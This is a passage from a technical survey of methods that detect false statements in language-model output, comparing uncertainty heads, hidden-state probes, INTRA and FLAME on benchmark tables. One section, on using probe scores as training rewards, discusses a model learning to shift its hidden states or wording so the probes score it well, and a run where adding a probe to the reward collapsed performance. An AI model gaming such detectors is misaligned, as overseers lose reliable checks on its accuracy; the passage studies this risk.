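Shelmanov and colleagues deliberately left out hidden states. They trained the same head on different inputs and compared the results by PR-AUC, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from catching few errors to catching them all. Hidden states alone scored 0.582, attention weights with probabilities scored 0.642, and all three combined scored 0.589. Heads that used hidden states began to memorize their training data after one to three passes, while heads that used attention could train for ten passes without memorizing it. A linear probe has far fewer parameters and might memorize less, so this result doesn't show that hidden states are worse for every classifier.

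### Training data and results for claims

To train the head for Mistral 7B, Shelmanov and colleagues had the model write 3,300 biographies, which GPT-4o split into 57,671 claims. GPT-4o then labeled each claim, first reasoning about it and then summarizing its verdict in one word. It could also answer "unknown" for general statements not worth checking. Labeling one model's biographies cost about $100.

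GPT-4o did not search the web, so the labels depend on what it learned in training. The researchers chose fairly famous subjects, which should make the labels more accurate. Even so, the head can learn to repeat GPT-4o's factual errors, and the test can't reveal them because GPT-4o also labeled the test claims.

Labels made with search can also be wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues had people check 100 claims, and the automatic verifier from the FActScore study, which consults Wikipedia, agreed with the human judgments only 77.2% of the time.

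The strongest untrained method in the comparison was claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues designed to ignore uncertainty about phrasing or about what to mention next. For each word, it looks at the alternatives that the model considered:

CCP = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradicts it)]

Suppose a model has written "Curie won a Nobel Prize in" and gives "1903" a probability of 0.5, "1911" 0.2 and "physics" 0.3 (invented figures). If a second model judges that "1911" contradicts "1903" and that "physics" is a different kind of information, CCP leaves out "physics" and is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. Curie won prizes in both years, so the example shows a weakness of the method, which is that it can treat a true alternative as a contradiction. The program scores a claim by multiplying the CCP values for its words and subtracting the result from 1.

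The table gives PR-AUC for Mistral 7B. The second column shows the share of unsupported claims, which is also the score that random guessing would get, so it is the baseline for each result. SAPLMA, the small neural network from earlier research, reads the hidden states of the claim's tokens in the original text. All the trained methods learned only from biographies.

| Test set | Guessing | CCP | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
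|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

The uncertainty head did best on every test set except landmarks, where it was almost level with SAPLMA. Its lead over CCP on unfamiliar subjects shows that it learned more than facts about biographies. A head trained on English biographies written by Google's Gemma 2 9B also worked in other languages, scoring 0.54 on Chinese biographies and 0.44 on German ones, compared with 0.23 and 0.15 for guessing.

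These changes of subject are fairly mild, however. Every prompt is a request for a description of something famous, and GPT-4o labeled all the English claims. Adding training data from the other subjects raised scores by at most 0.02. The results are weak evidence of how the head would do on obscure people, arguments or legal advice.

### What reading in place gains and misses

Probing the original tokens keeps context that a restated claim can lose, and it can also locate an error precisely. Gupta and Buscaldi excluded probes like those of Han and colleagues from their comparison of token-level detectors because a single score for a claim doesn't show which of its tokens are wrong.

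The gain in speed depends on the unit being scored. Unlike an entity probe, an uncertainty head that scores claims can run only after an extractor has identified them, but Shelmanov and colleagues also released versions that score individual tokens without an extractor.

Checking entities works less well when the error is in how they relate. In the sentence "Henri Becquerel was a student of Marie Curie," both people are real, but Becquerel was an established physicist before Curie began her research. An entity-based system has no invented name to flag here, while a claim-based system would check the whole statement.

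The probe could still catch this error at the word "Curie", where the hidden state can reflect everything before it, including "was a student of". Whether it does depends on the training labels. Claude was instructed to judge each entity in context, and it sometimes marked a longer phrase when it couldn't attribute an error to one entity. One example is "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", which names a real institution but may be false of the person. Such phrases are a minority, as half of the marked spans have five tokens or fewer and 90% have 13 or fewer. Obeso and colleagues don't report separate results for this kind of error, so their AUROCs don't show how many such errors the probes miss.

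A probe on the original tokens may also have to judge a name or date before the model has written the rest of the claim. In the sentence "In 1905, Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics," the date comes before the person and the event. The hidden state at "1905" therefore can't reflect whether the date fits the rest of the sentence, except insofar as the model has already planned it. A probe on the last token of a restated claim doesn't have this problem. The uncertainty head may reduce it by combining information from all of the claim's tokens.

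The linear probe's AUROC of 0.867 is not directly comparable with the 0.745 that Han and colleagues got by restating claims from a Llama model of the same size. The first figure is for entities and the second is for claims, and the two groups used different texts, labels and amounts of training data. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same answers and count how many false statements each one finds.

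### Stopping an answer early

An entity probe works during generation, so a system can use it to stop the model before it gives a wrong answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When the probe's score for any token exceeded a threshold, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement like "I don't know".

They report how often each model attempted a question and how often those answers were correct. The table converts these rates into answers per 1,000 questions, without the probe and with the probe at a threshold of 0.5.

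| Model | Correct, without → with probe | Wrong, without → with probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 |

For every model, the probe removed between 80% and 87% of the wrong answers, but also about half or more of the correct ones. For the largest model, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 28% to only 50%. Filtering answers this way could make sense where a wrong answer is much worse than none, but Obeso and colleagues consider it impractical for ordinary use.

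### Using probe scores to train a model

A factual accuracy score that takes little compute could also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Features as Rewards* at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B and trained their probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

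One probe finds the entities in an answer, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination. When the second probe flags an entity, the program asks the model in a separate conversation to keep, retract or correct what it wrote. Two other probes then grade the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is the relevant grade multiplied by scores for readability and staying on topic. The training therefore rewards the model for fixing errors, and the probe that detects hallucinations doesn't supply the reward.

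A model trained on a probe's score might learn to change its hidden states so that the probe gives high scores, without becoming more accurate. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the text written by the model in training. That model could raise its reward only by writing something different, although it could still have found wording that misled the probes.

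The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. That figure has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.
- 35 points came from putting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely.
- 13 points came from fixing individual errors.

The full system also generated 32 candidate fixes for each flagged entity and used the probes to choose among them. Much of the benefit doesn't require training. The original model made about 31% fewer errors when it used the same detectors and its fixes were inserted into the answer. According to Goodfire's own account, *Features as Rewards*, inserting the original model's fixes reduced later errors by 24.9 points.

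Without inserted fixes, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so its improvement does not come from saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. However, they used Gemini both to label the probes' training data and to judge the final results, so any consistent errors it made would affect both.

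The reward probes could still rank candidate fixes after training. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 candidates, once with hidden states from the original model and once with those from the trained model, and the share of successful fixes was essentially the same. This result comes from one training run and doesn't show whether the probes' scores still matched actual frequencies.

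The evidence for the hallucination probe is less direct. Before training, it had an AUROC of 0.94 on entities that Gemini had marked. On the trained model's answers, with entities marked by the other probe, 85% of its alarms were correct and it caught 56% of the hallucinations. These are different measures on different spans, so comparing them doesn't show whether training made the probe less accurate.

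Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) got a much worse result in a smaller experiment, reported in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. A linear probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe's score to the reward. This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because the task and model are very different. Still, a probe's accuracy before training is not enough to show that its scores are safe to use as a reward. Prasad and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to evade their probes if training continued for longer.

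## Checking claims from any source without retrieval

A probe on the original tokens needs the whole answer, but a checker often has only the claim. The claim might come from a newspaper, a social media post or a chatbot whose hidden states are private. Vazhentsev and colleagues define a task in which the checker scores a claim from its text alone, without the question that prompted it, the surrounding text or a search. The checker can use only what an open model learned in training. Their probe, INTRA, reads restated claims, as Han and colleagues' probes do, but the claims can come from people or from any model.

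### How INTRA scores a claim

INTRA presents the claim to an open model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, as if the model had written it in reply to the instruction "Generate true statement". The model processes this text once and generates nothing. INTRA then turns the model's hidden states into a score in three steps.

At each layer it uses, INTRA combines the hidden states of the claim's tokens into a single vector v:

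a_j = exp(q·h_j) / [sum of exp(q·h_k) over all tokens k]

v = sum of a_j × h_j over all tokens j

Here h_j is the hidden state of token j, and q is a list of numbers learned in training. The more closely a token's hidden state matches q, the more weight the token gets. If q·h_j is 0, 0 and 2 for three tokens, their weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The probe can therefore give the most weight to a date or a name anywhere in the claim, without relying on the last token.

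A linear classifier, separate for each layer, then scores the combined vector:

s = sigmoid(w·v + b)

The training label is 1 for a false claim, so a high score means the claim is probably false. With Llama, the main version of INTRA uses layers 11 to 22.

The last step merges the layers' scores with a regression:

final score = c + sum of β_l × Q_l(s_l) over the chosen layers l

The regression learns the constant c and a weight β_l for each layer. Q_l is quantile normalization, which puts the layers on a common scale by using each score's rank within its layer rather than its size. In an invented example, the scores at one layer all fall between 0.45 and 0.55, while those at another run from 0.05 to 0.95. A score of 0.54 is very high for the first layer and ordinary for the second, so normalization gives it a higher value at the first.

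The weighting of tokens comes from CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023). In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, they trained probes to find statements in news summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions that a given source did not support. The probes were about as good as an expert annotator on familiar data, but generalized poorly from one task to another. Vazhentsev and colleagues compare INTRA with the token-weighting probe, which they call Sheeps, so their results show roughly how much INTRA gains by combining layers.

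### One training set and nine tests

The benchmark compares 18 methods on three fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. The methods that need training are trained only on PopQA claims, except the uncertainty head, which Shelmanov and colleagues had already trained on other data. The PopQA test claims use different entities and question templates from the training claims.

| Dataset | Origin of the claims | Claims kept | Removed by filter |
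|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama's answers to questions about famous and obscure entities | 5,494 | 21% |
| WildHallucinations | Llama's long answers about subjects missing from Wikipedia | 36,427 | 22% |
| UHead | Mistral 7B's long answers about famous subjects | 921 | 55% |
| AVeriTeC | Public claims checked by human fact-checkers | 349 | 18% |
| X-Fact | Short statements in 25 languages, labeled by fact-checkers | 1,131 | 51% |
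| Common Claims | Statements by GPT-3, labeled by people | 4,450 | 0% |
| Cities, Companies, CounterFact | Mostly simple sentence templates | 3,896 | 0% |

The filter is a larger Llama model that keeps a claim only if it names its subject and describes something specific to that subject. The filter does not consider whether the claim is true. It accepts "Moby was born Richard Melville Hall" but rejects "He rose to international fame". It also rejects "The album *Play* came out in 1999", because several albums could have that title.

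Such a filter is reasonable when the checker sees only the claim, but it makes the test easier than ordinary use, where extractors produce many claims with missing context. It removed more than half of the UHead claims, and the benchmark doesn't measure how the methods would have scored them. A working system would need a similar filter, and would either leave the rejected claims unchecked or send them back to the extractor for more context.

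### How INTRA compares with asking and searching

The simplest alternative is to ask the same model whether the claim is true. The prompt includes ten examples and requests a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE". A second version adds retrieved documents. A third comparison uses GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, without retrieval. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three small models, with separate averages for PopQA and for the eight datasets that INTRA was not trained on.

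| Method | All nine datasets | PopQA | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 0.840 | 0.847 | 0.839 |
| Asking with retrieval | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| INTRA | 0.733 | 0.866 | 0.717 |
| Asking | 0.720 | 0.666 | 0.726 |
| Sheeps | 0.720 | 0.870 | 0.701 |

INTRA has the best overall average of the retrieval-free methods that use the small models. Its lead over asking the model comes entirely from PopQA, and asking did slightly better on the other eight datasets. INTRA beat Sheeps by 0.016 on those eight, so combining layers seems to help with unfamiliar claims. Even the probability that a model assigns to the claim's words, which requires no training, had an overall average of 0.688.

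On Llama 3.1, INTRA and asking with retrieval both averaged 0.777. This tie also depends on PopQA, where INTRA scored 0.893 and the retrieval method 0.728. On the other eight datasets, retrieval averaged 0.783 and INTRA 0.762. Retrieval's lead in the average over all nine datasets was larger with Ministral (0.782 to 0.728) and Phi-4-mini (0.765 to 0.695). Across the three models, the two methods had nearly the same PR-AUC, 0.690 for INTRA and 0.689 for retrieval. PR-AUC puts more weight on whether the flagged claims are false.

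AUROC may also understate how well asking the model works. If the score is just the final "TRUE" or "FALSE", all claims with the same verdict tie, whereas a probe can still rank them. A graded score, such as the difference between the model's values for the two words, would make the comparison fairer.

INTRA's clearest advantage is speed. On Ministral, it took 0.056 seconds per claim, compared with 0.25 seconds for asking the model and 0.95 seconds for asking it with retrieval. A system could therefore use a fast score to decide which claims need retrieval. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a similar system that uses the model's own confidence instead of a probe. It gives a verdict immediately if two measures of confidence are both high, and otherwise chooses another way to verify the claim.

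The benchmark suggests where a search is worth the time. Retrieval raised the AUROC of asking Llama from 0.629 to 0.744 on AVeriTeC and from 0.519 to 0.733 on X-Fact, the two sets of claims from fact-checkers. It did not improve results on the other seven datasets. Fact-checkers often deal with recent or disputed events, which a model may not have learned about.

### Which methods transfer to new claims

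The next table shows AUROC on each dataset with Llama 3.1 as the model.

| Dataset | INTRA | Difference-of-means | Uncertainty head | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.893 | 0.795 | 0.657 | 0.728 |
| WildHallucinations | 0.735 | 0.563 | 0.742 | 0.738 |
| UHead | 0.664 | 0.574 | 0.712 | 0.728 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.667 | 0.630 | 0.521 | 0.629 |
| X-Fact | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.526 | 0.519 |
| Common Claims | 0.750 | 0.679 | 0.689 | 0.743 |
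| Cities | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.986 |
| Companies | 0.930 | 0.751 | 0.669 | 0.895 |
| CounterFact | 0.791 | 0.821 | 0.545 | 0.754 |

Marks and Tegmark introduced the difference-of-means probe along with the Cities dataset. Even when trained on PopQA, the probe ranks the Cities sentences almost perfectly, but it does only slightly better than guessing on claims from long answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues see this as a sign that researchers have tuned their methods to a few widely used template datasets, or that models saw those datasets in training.

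The results for the other two models complicate that explanation. With Ministral, the difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of only 0.580 on Cities, its own dataset. With Phi-4-mini, it had the best average of any retrieval-free method using that model (0.733) and scored 0.700 on WildHallucinations. Its performance therefore seems to depend heavily on the model. A simpler reason for the high scores on Cities is that the facts are easy, since Llama scores 0.986 when asked directly. Several methods score above 0.98 on Cities, so their results there can no longer show which one is best.

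The uncertainty head showed the opposite pattern. It was available only for Llama and had been trained on claims from long biographies. Among the methods using Llama, it came first on WildHallucinations, though only by 0.004. On the UHead claims, which come from its developers' own research, it had a lower AUROC than asking the model but a much higher PR-AUC (0.626 against 0.405), close to GPT-4.1's 0.628. It did much worse than INTRA on most of the shorter and template-based claims. The head uses attention weights and output probabilities, which may differ between a claim that stands alone and one within a long answer.

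Layer choice has a large effect on transfer. Vazhentsev and colleagues retrained INTRA on different groups of Llama's layers. The averages below show PopQA separately from the other eight datasets.

| Layers used | PopQA | Other eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.849 | 0.629 |
| 11–22 | 0.893 | 0.762 |
| 16 only | 0.872 | 0.728 |
| 24–32 | 0.867 | 0.657 |

Testing only on PopQA makes the early layers look nearly as good as the middle ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a more extreme case. Probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4 onward, but on negated versions of the same facts, probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

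Early layers are enough for some other tasks. CH-Wang and colleagues' probes reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4, but those probes looked for conflicts with a source already in the prompt. To check a claim without a source, the model has to recall the fact, which may take more layers.

A probe can also do well on its training dataset by learning which kinds of questions the model usually gets wrong. That would help explain why INTRA on an 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4.1 on PopQA, 0.893 to 0.847, but trailed it on seven of the other eight datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh likewise attribute their probes' poor transfer to differences in answer format and error type between datasets.

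### Rare entities

PopQA records how popular each entity is, so Vazhentsev and colleagues divided its claims into five groups by popularity. INTRA did significantly better than the next-best method in all five. Asking the model was relatively strong for the rarest entities. Methods based on the probability of the text failed on those entities and improved as popularity rose, presumably because an unfamiliar name makes a sentence improbable whether or not it is true.

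These results do not show that a probe trained on famous subjects will work on obscure ones, because INTRA's training claims covered the same range of popularity as its test claims. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on the quiz questions of TriviaQA and tested them on PopQA. Across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, their best design had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.68. They also kept at most one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, so a probe had less to gain from recognizing difficult questions.

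They also compressed the 2,304 numbers in each hidden state of Google's Gemma 2 2B before training the probe. With 64 numbers left, the probe kept 85% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, another question set, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 left, it was no longer significantly better than guessing on PopQA, although it still worked on the other two datasets. The information a probe needs for rare entities may therefore be spread more widely through the hidden state, and a probe that fits common facts well can miss it.

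WildHallucinations is a stronger test of INTRA because its subjects are missing from Wikipedia and its claims come from long answers. INTRA's AUROC on this dataset ranged from 0.693 to 0.735 across the three models. On answers with up to six claims, INTRA did better than asking, but it did worse on answers with 7 to 12. Neither the error rate nor the quality of detection changed steadily from the beginning of an answer to the end. Min and colleagues, by contrast, found that later claims in biographies were less accurate.

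### Other languages

INTRA's AUROC on X-Fact was between 0.571 and 0.587 for all three models, which is close to guessing. Asking the models to judge the claims was worse on average, partly because they refused to judge up to 58% of the non-English ones. Even GPT-4.1 reached only 0.628.

Only five of the 25 languages had enough claims for a separate analysis, and no method was best in all five. INTRA was best for Georgian (0.64). Claim-conditioned probability, which compares alternative words by meaning, was best for Indonesian (0.67) and Romanian (0.71), and methods based on text probability were best for Tamil and Portuguese. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose the best method for each language after seeing the results and used a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.10), so these figures are a poor basis for choosing a method by language.

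Language may not be the main obstacle. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,500 short claims in eight languages. Outside English, the models averaged an AUROC of 0.823 when asked for a verdict, while linear probes on their hidden states averaged 0.910. In English, the figures were 0.870 and 0.935. The gap was largest for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in Arabic, where the model scored 0.523 when asked and a probe scored 0.871.

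The claims in that study were all translated from English and came from a dataset that pairs a subject and a relation with a right or wrong object. They resemble the template sentences on which INTRA also does well. X-Fact, by contrast, contains statements that fact-checkers chose to investigate. INTRA was nearly as weak on AVeriTeC, whose claims are in English, averaging 0.596 compared with 0.580 on X-Fact. So the type of claim probably matters more than the language.

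Ahmad and colleagues also improved the models' own verdicts in languages other than English. Their program shifts and rotates the hidden state at up to three layers so that a translated claim lies close to its English version. It calculates the shift and rotation from 750 pairs of translated claims and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The average AUROC for these languages rose from 0.823 to 0.859, and the Arabic result above rose from 0.523 to 0.841. The models had evidently encoded some information about truth that their answers did not reflect.

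### Ranking without calibration

Vazhentsev and colleagues report only AUROC and PR-AUC, which measure ranking, so INTRA's calibration remains untested. It may not carry over between datasets, because the share of false claims differs widely. A method that ranks at random has a PR-AUC equal to that share, and methods close to random scored about 0.75 on PopQA, the training dataset, and 0.18 on WildHallucinations, the largest test set. So about three-quarters of the claims were false in PopQA, but fewer than a fifth were false in WildHallucinations. If a probe were perfectly calibrated on PopQA and only this share changed, a claim it scored as 90% likely to be false would have only about a 40% chance of being false in WildHallucinations.

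Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured both ranking and calibration for a method that also needs only the text of a claim. It uses a model's word probabilities instead of a probe:

p = sigmoid(log P(claim, given a "factual" prompt) − log P(claim, given a "non-factual" prompt) + log prior odds)

The prior odds are the number of true claims expected for each false one. When true and false claims are equally common, the log of the prior odds is 0. When the researchers left this term at 0 but varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90%, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.1 in the balanced data to 0.4 in the most extreme case. Using the correct odds reduced ECE to as little as 0.04 without changing AUROC. The correction is easy to apply but requires knowing in advance roughly what share of the new claims is false.

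A low calibration error can also mislead. The method's ECE was much better in Hindi (0.060) than in English (0.158), but its AUROC was lower, at only 0.581 compared with 0.778. Half of the claims were true, so scores that stay close to 0.5 match the overall frequency but give little information about any single claim. Srey and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between a score and the actual outcome (1 or 0). In Hindi it was 0.248, almost exactly the 0.25 that would result from scoring every claim 0.5.

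## Checking subject–relation–object triples

Knowledge graphs such as Freebase and Wikidata store millions of facts as triples, so researchers who check claims in this form can get labeled true examples without paying annotators or running searches. However, turning a sentence into a triple can lose dates and conditions. Xue and colleagues built FLAME to find facts missing from such graphs, but one of its tests is a true-or-false check.

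### How FLAME scores a triple

FLAME turns the triple into a short question, such as "Is this true: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw?" A language model processes the question without answering it. FLAME saves the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer, and a small two-layer neural network classifies the triple as true or false from it.

The middle layers are a sensible choice because the relevant information builds up at the last token over successive layers. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, added noise to the subject or the relation in a prompt, then restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. At the last token of Mistral 7B, layers 4 to 15 carried information about the relation only, and both subject and relation had an effect from layer 16 onward. A probe at layer 10 might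 therefore detect that the question is about a birthplace, but not whose. Their prompts asked for the object instead of stating it, so the exact layers may differ for FLAME. In *RADAR* (2026), another system that classifies triples from hidden states, accuracy rose with depth but then fell in the layers closest to the output.

The table shows accuracy on two sets of Freebase triples: FB13, which has 13 relations, and FB15K-237N, which has 93. Half of the triples are false, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. All the methods except the last use LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model.

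| Method | Training examples | FB13 | FB15K-237N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 0 | 0.699 | 0.573 |
| FLAME, no descriptions | 3,000 | 0.855 | 0.674 |
| FLAME, with descriptions | 3,000 | 0.912 | 0.726 |
| Fine-tune the model | 3,000 | 0.727 | 0.614 |
| Fine-tune the model | All | 0.892 | 0.748 |
| Best method using only the graph | All | 0.862 | 0.697 |

FLAME clearly beats direct questions, even without descriptions. But LLaMA-7B was bad at answering such questions. When Xue and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, its accuracy on FB13 fell to 0.501. The probe's advantage over direct questions would probably be smaller with a newer model that follows instructions well.

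A linear probe (logistic regression) does almost as well as the neural network. Without descriptions, it scored 0.839 on FB13 and 0.662 on FB15K-237N, which is 0.016 and 0.012 below the network. A weighted sum of the internal state's values therefore captures most of the information the network uses.

### Names that fit more than one thing

A triple identifies its subject only by name, and the model may associate that name with something else. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads from a hidden state what a model is likely to output about a name. For Rolf Thommessen, whom their dataset lists as an actor, the top result was "whistlebl". They think the model associated the name with Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on whistleblowing. If so, a probe that checks a triple about the actor would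 be reading hidden states that are partly about the firm.

FLAME deals with this by putting a description of each entity before the question. The program collects the triples directly connected to an entity in the graph, and GPT-3.5 rewrites them as a short description. If the graph links "Paris" to Lamar County, for example, the description can make clear that the triple is about the city in Texas.

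On FB13 and FB15K-237N, the neighboring triples had to be rewritten as prose to improve accuracy. When Xue and colleagues joined them into a list instead, accuracy was 0.842 on FB13 and 0.671 on FB15K-237N, slightly worse than with no description. They suggest that models handle prose better because it resembles their training text. On UMLS, a set of medical triples, even the prose descriptions lowered accuracy, from 0.882 to 0.860, perhaps because medical terms are already precise.

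Part of the improvement may have other causes. GPT-3.5 could have added facts that LLaMA-7B had not learned. The neighboring triples could also have included the triple being tested, since Xue and colleagues don't mention removing it. But a plain list of the neighboring triples would then have included it too, and the list did not help, so this leak is probably not the main reason for the improvement.

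### Why a swapped entity is easy to reject

FLAME's test triples come from knowledge graphs, not from a model's own answers. Knowledge graphs contain only facts that someone believed to be true, so Xue and colleagues made false triples by replacing the subject or object of true ones. As with SAPLMA's template sentences, results on these triples may not carry over to the errors that language models make.

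Take the true triple (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and three false versions of it:

- **(Marie Curie, born in, Grammy Award).** A checker can reject this if it has learned that people are born in places.
- **(Marie Curie, born in, Buenos Aires).** The object is now a city, but a checker can still reject it because nothing else about Curie suggests Argentina.
- **(Marie Curie, born in, Kraków).** Kraków is a Polish city and fits everything else about Curie, so a checker has to know where she was actually born.

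Random swaps mostly produce triples like the first two, while a language model that gets the birthplace wrong is more likely to write one like the third.

Test sets do contain triples with mismatched types. In *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, Cui (2026) trained a classifier that reads a triple together with a sentence another model generates from it. The classifier gave a score of 0.0000003 to a false triple that treated Bruce Cohen, a person, as a film released in the United States. Its accuracy on four test sets was 89% to 92%, but it gave a score of 0.9998 to a false triple about the release of *The Grudge* in Buenos Aires.

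Real model errors often name an object of the right type. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about real people, products and places. One model named Nike as the developer of the iISO flash shoe, which is a camera fitting. Nike is a company that makes products, so a checker that tests only types would accept this answer.

For this reason, Safavi and Koutra (2020) built a harder test in *CoDEx*. They had several graph-based models predict the object of each triple and kept predictions that were missing from the graph but were of the right type and in a model's top ten. They then labeled these by hand, because a missing fact can still be true. One of the resulting false triples is (Frédéric Chopin, occupation, conductor), which is plausible for a pianist and composer. They found that random swaps, by contrast, were trivially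 easy for the best models.

The last row of the table above also suggests that FLAME's test is fairly easy. Methods that learn only from the pattern of links in the graph, with no language model, did slightly better than FLAME without descriptions, although they had far more training data. Their results show that much of the task doesn't require the knowledge stored in a language model. Xue and colleagues did not test FLAME on plausible errors like the one about Chopin.

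### Predicting the object from the subject

Another approach is to predict the object and compare it with the one in the triple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple formula can often do this:

o ≈ β × W × s + b

s is the hidden state at the last token of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and o is the last token's hidden state after the last layer. The matrix W describes how o changes when s changes slightly, and b is a constant vector. Each relation, such as "plays the instrument", has its own W and b, which are averages over eight examples. The number β increases the effect of the subject, which W tends to underestimate. The model's output layer turns the result into next-token probabilities.

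To check the triple (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, guitar), a program would apply the formula to the hidden state for "Miles Davis" and find how highly "guitar" ranks. If "trumpet" ranked first and "guitar" far below, the program would flag the triple. This method needs eight true examples per relation but no false ones.

One experiment by Hernandez and colleagues comes close to such a checker. They used misleading prompts to get false answers from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For instance, one prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then left the same sentence for GPT-J to complete. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in only 2% of these cases. The formula, applied to the hidden state for "England" or the equivalent subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. The experiment used only facts that GPT-J got right without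 the misleading prompts, so it shows that the method can recover a fact that the model has learned but does not output.

How well the formula works depends heavily on the relation. Hernandez and colleagues measured how often the formula's top token matched the model's, which they call faithfulness. Almost half of their 47 relations scored above 60%. In GPT-J, faithfulness was about 84% for capital cities, 78% for an athlete's sport and 41% for a person's occupation. For company CEOs it was below 6%, even though GPT-J named many CEOs correctly. The worst relations tend to have people or companies as objects, perhaps because there are too many possible answers for such a simple formula to encode. Rohweder and colleagues found a similar range in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for a person's father.

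The formula may miss plausible errors even when its faithfulness is high. Rohweder and colleagues tested it on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo gave the correct capital for all 22, but the formula did so for only 12. It would therefore be unreliable for checking a triple such as (Australia, capital, Sydney). Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. They found that these linear maps extract coarse properties that many relations share, rather than one distinct relation each.

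Faithfulness also measures agreement with the model, not with the facts, so a faithful formula will confirm any error the model has learned. Lu and colleagues asked four models about made-up people, companies and places, and found that the better a linear map fitted a relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The relations easiest to check this way may therefore be the ones where models most readily make things up.

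Choosing only the top-ranked object doesn't work for relations with several correct objects, such as the countries that border a given country. In *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023) tested BERT, an older model, with a separate probability threshold for each relation. Their best methods for selecting objects reached an F1 of only about 50%. When they asked BERT to confirm each candidate with "yes" or "no", it answered "yes" to nearly all of them for most relations.

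### Comparing each relation with a constant guess

Some relations have so few common answers that a formula can score well without using the subject. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo which university each of 91 people attended, the first token of its answer was "University" for 54 of them, so a formula that always returned "University" would match the model 59% of the time. Those matches would not identify where anyone studied, since many universities have names that begin with that word.

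Setting β to 0 gives a constant guess of this kind, because it leaves only b, which is the same for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues found that average faithfulness in GPT-J was 17% with β at 0 and 59% at the best setting. So the subject matters a great deal on average, but much less for some relations.

A rule that always favors the same object can also do well on true-or-false tests. Suppose a test has 100 true triples about nationality, 80 of which have "United States" as the object, and 100 false ones with objects drawn evenly from 50 countries. About two of the false triples will also have "United States" as the object. A rule that accepts "United States" and rejects everything else would be right on 80 true triples and about 98 false ones, an accuracy of 89%. A probe could learn this rule from its training data and reach the same accuracy without using any information about the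 people in the triples.

Safavi and Koutra found that a trivial frequency rule covers a relatively large share of the relations in FB15K-237, a widely used set of Freebase triples. Xue and colleagues report one accuracy figure per dataset, so we can't tell how much of FLAME's accuracy such rules could explain. It would be clearer to report the probe's accuracy on each relation next to that of the best rule that ignores the subject.

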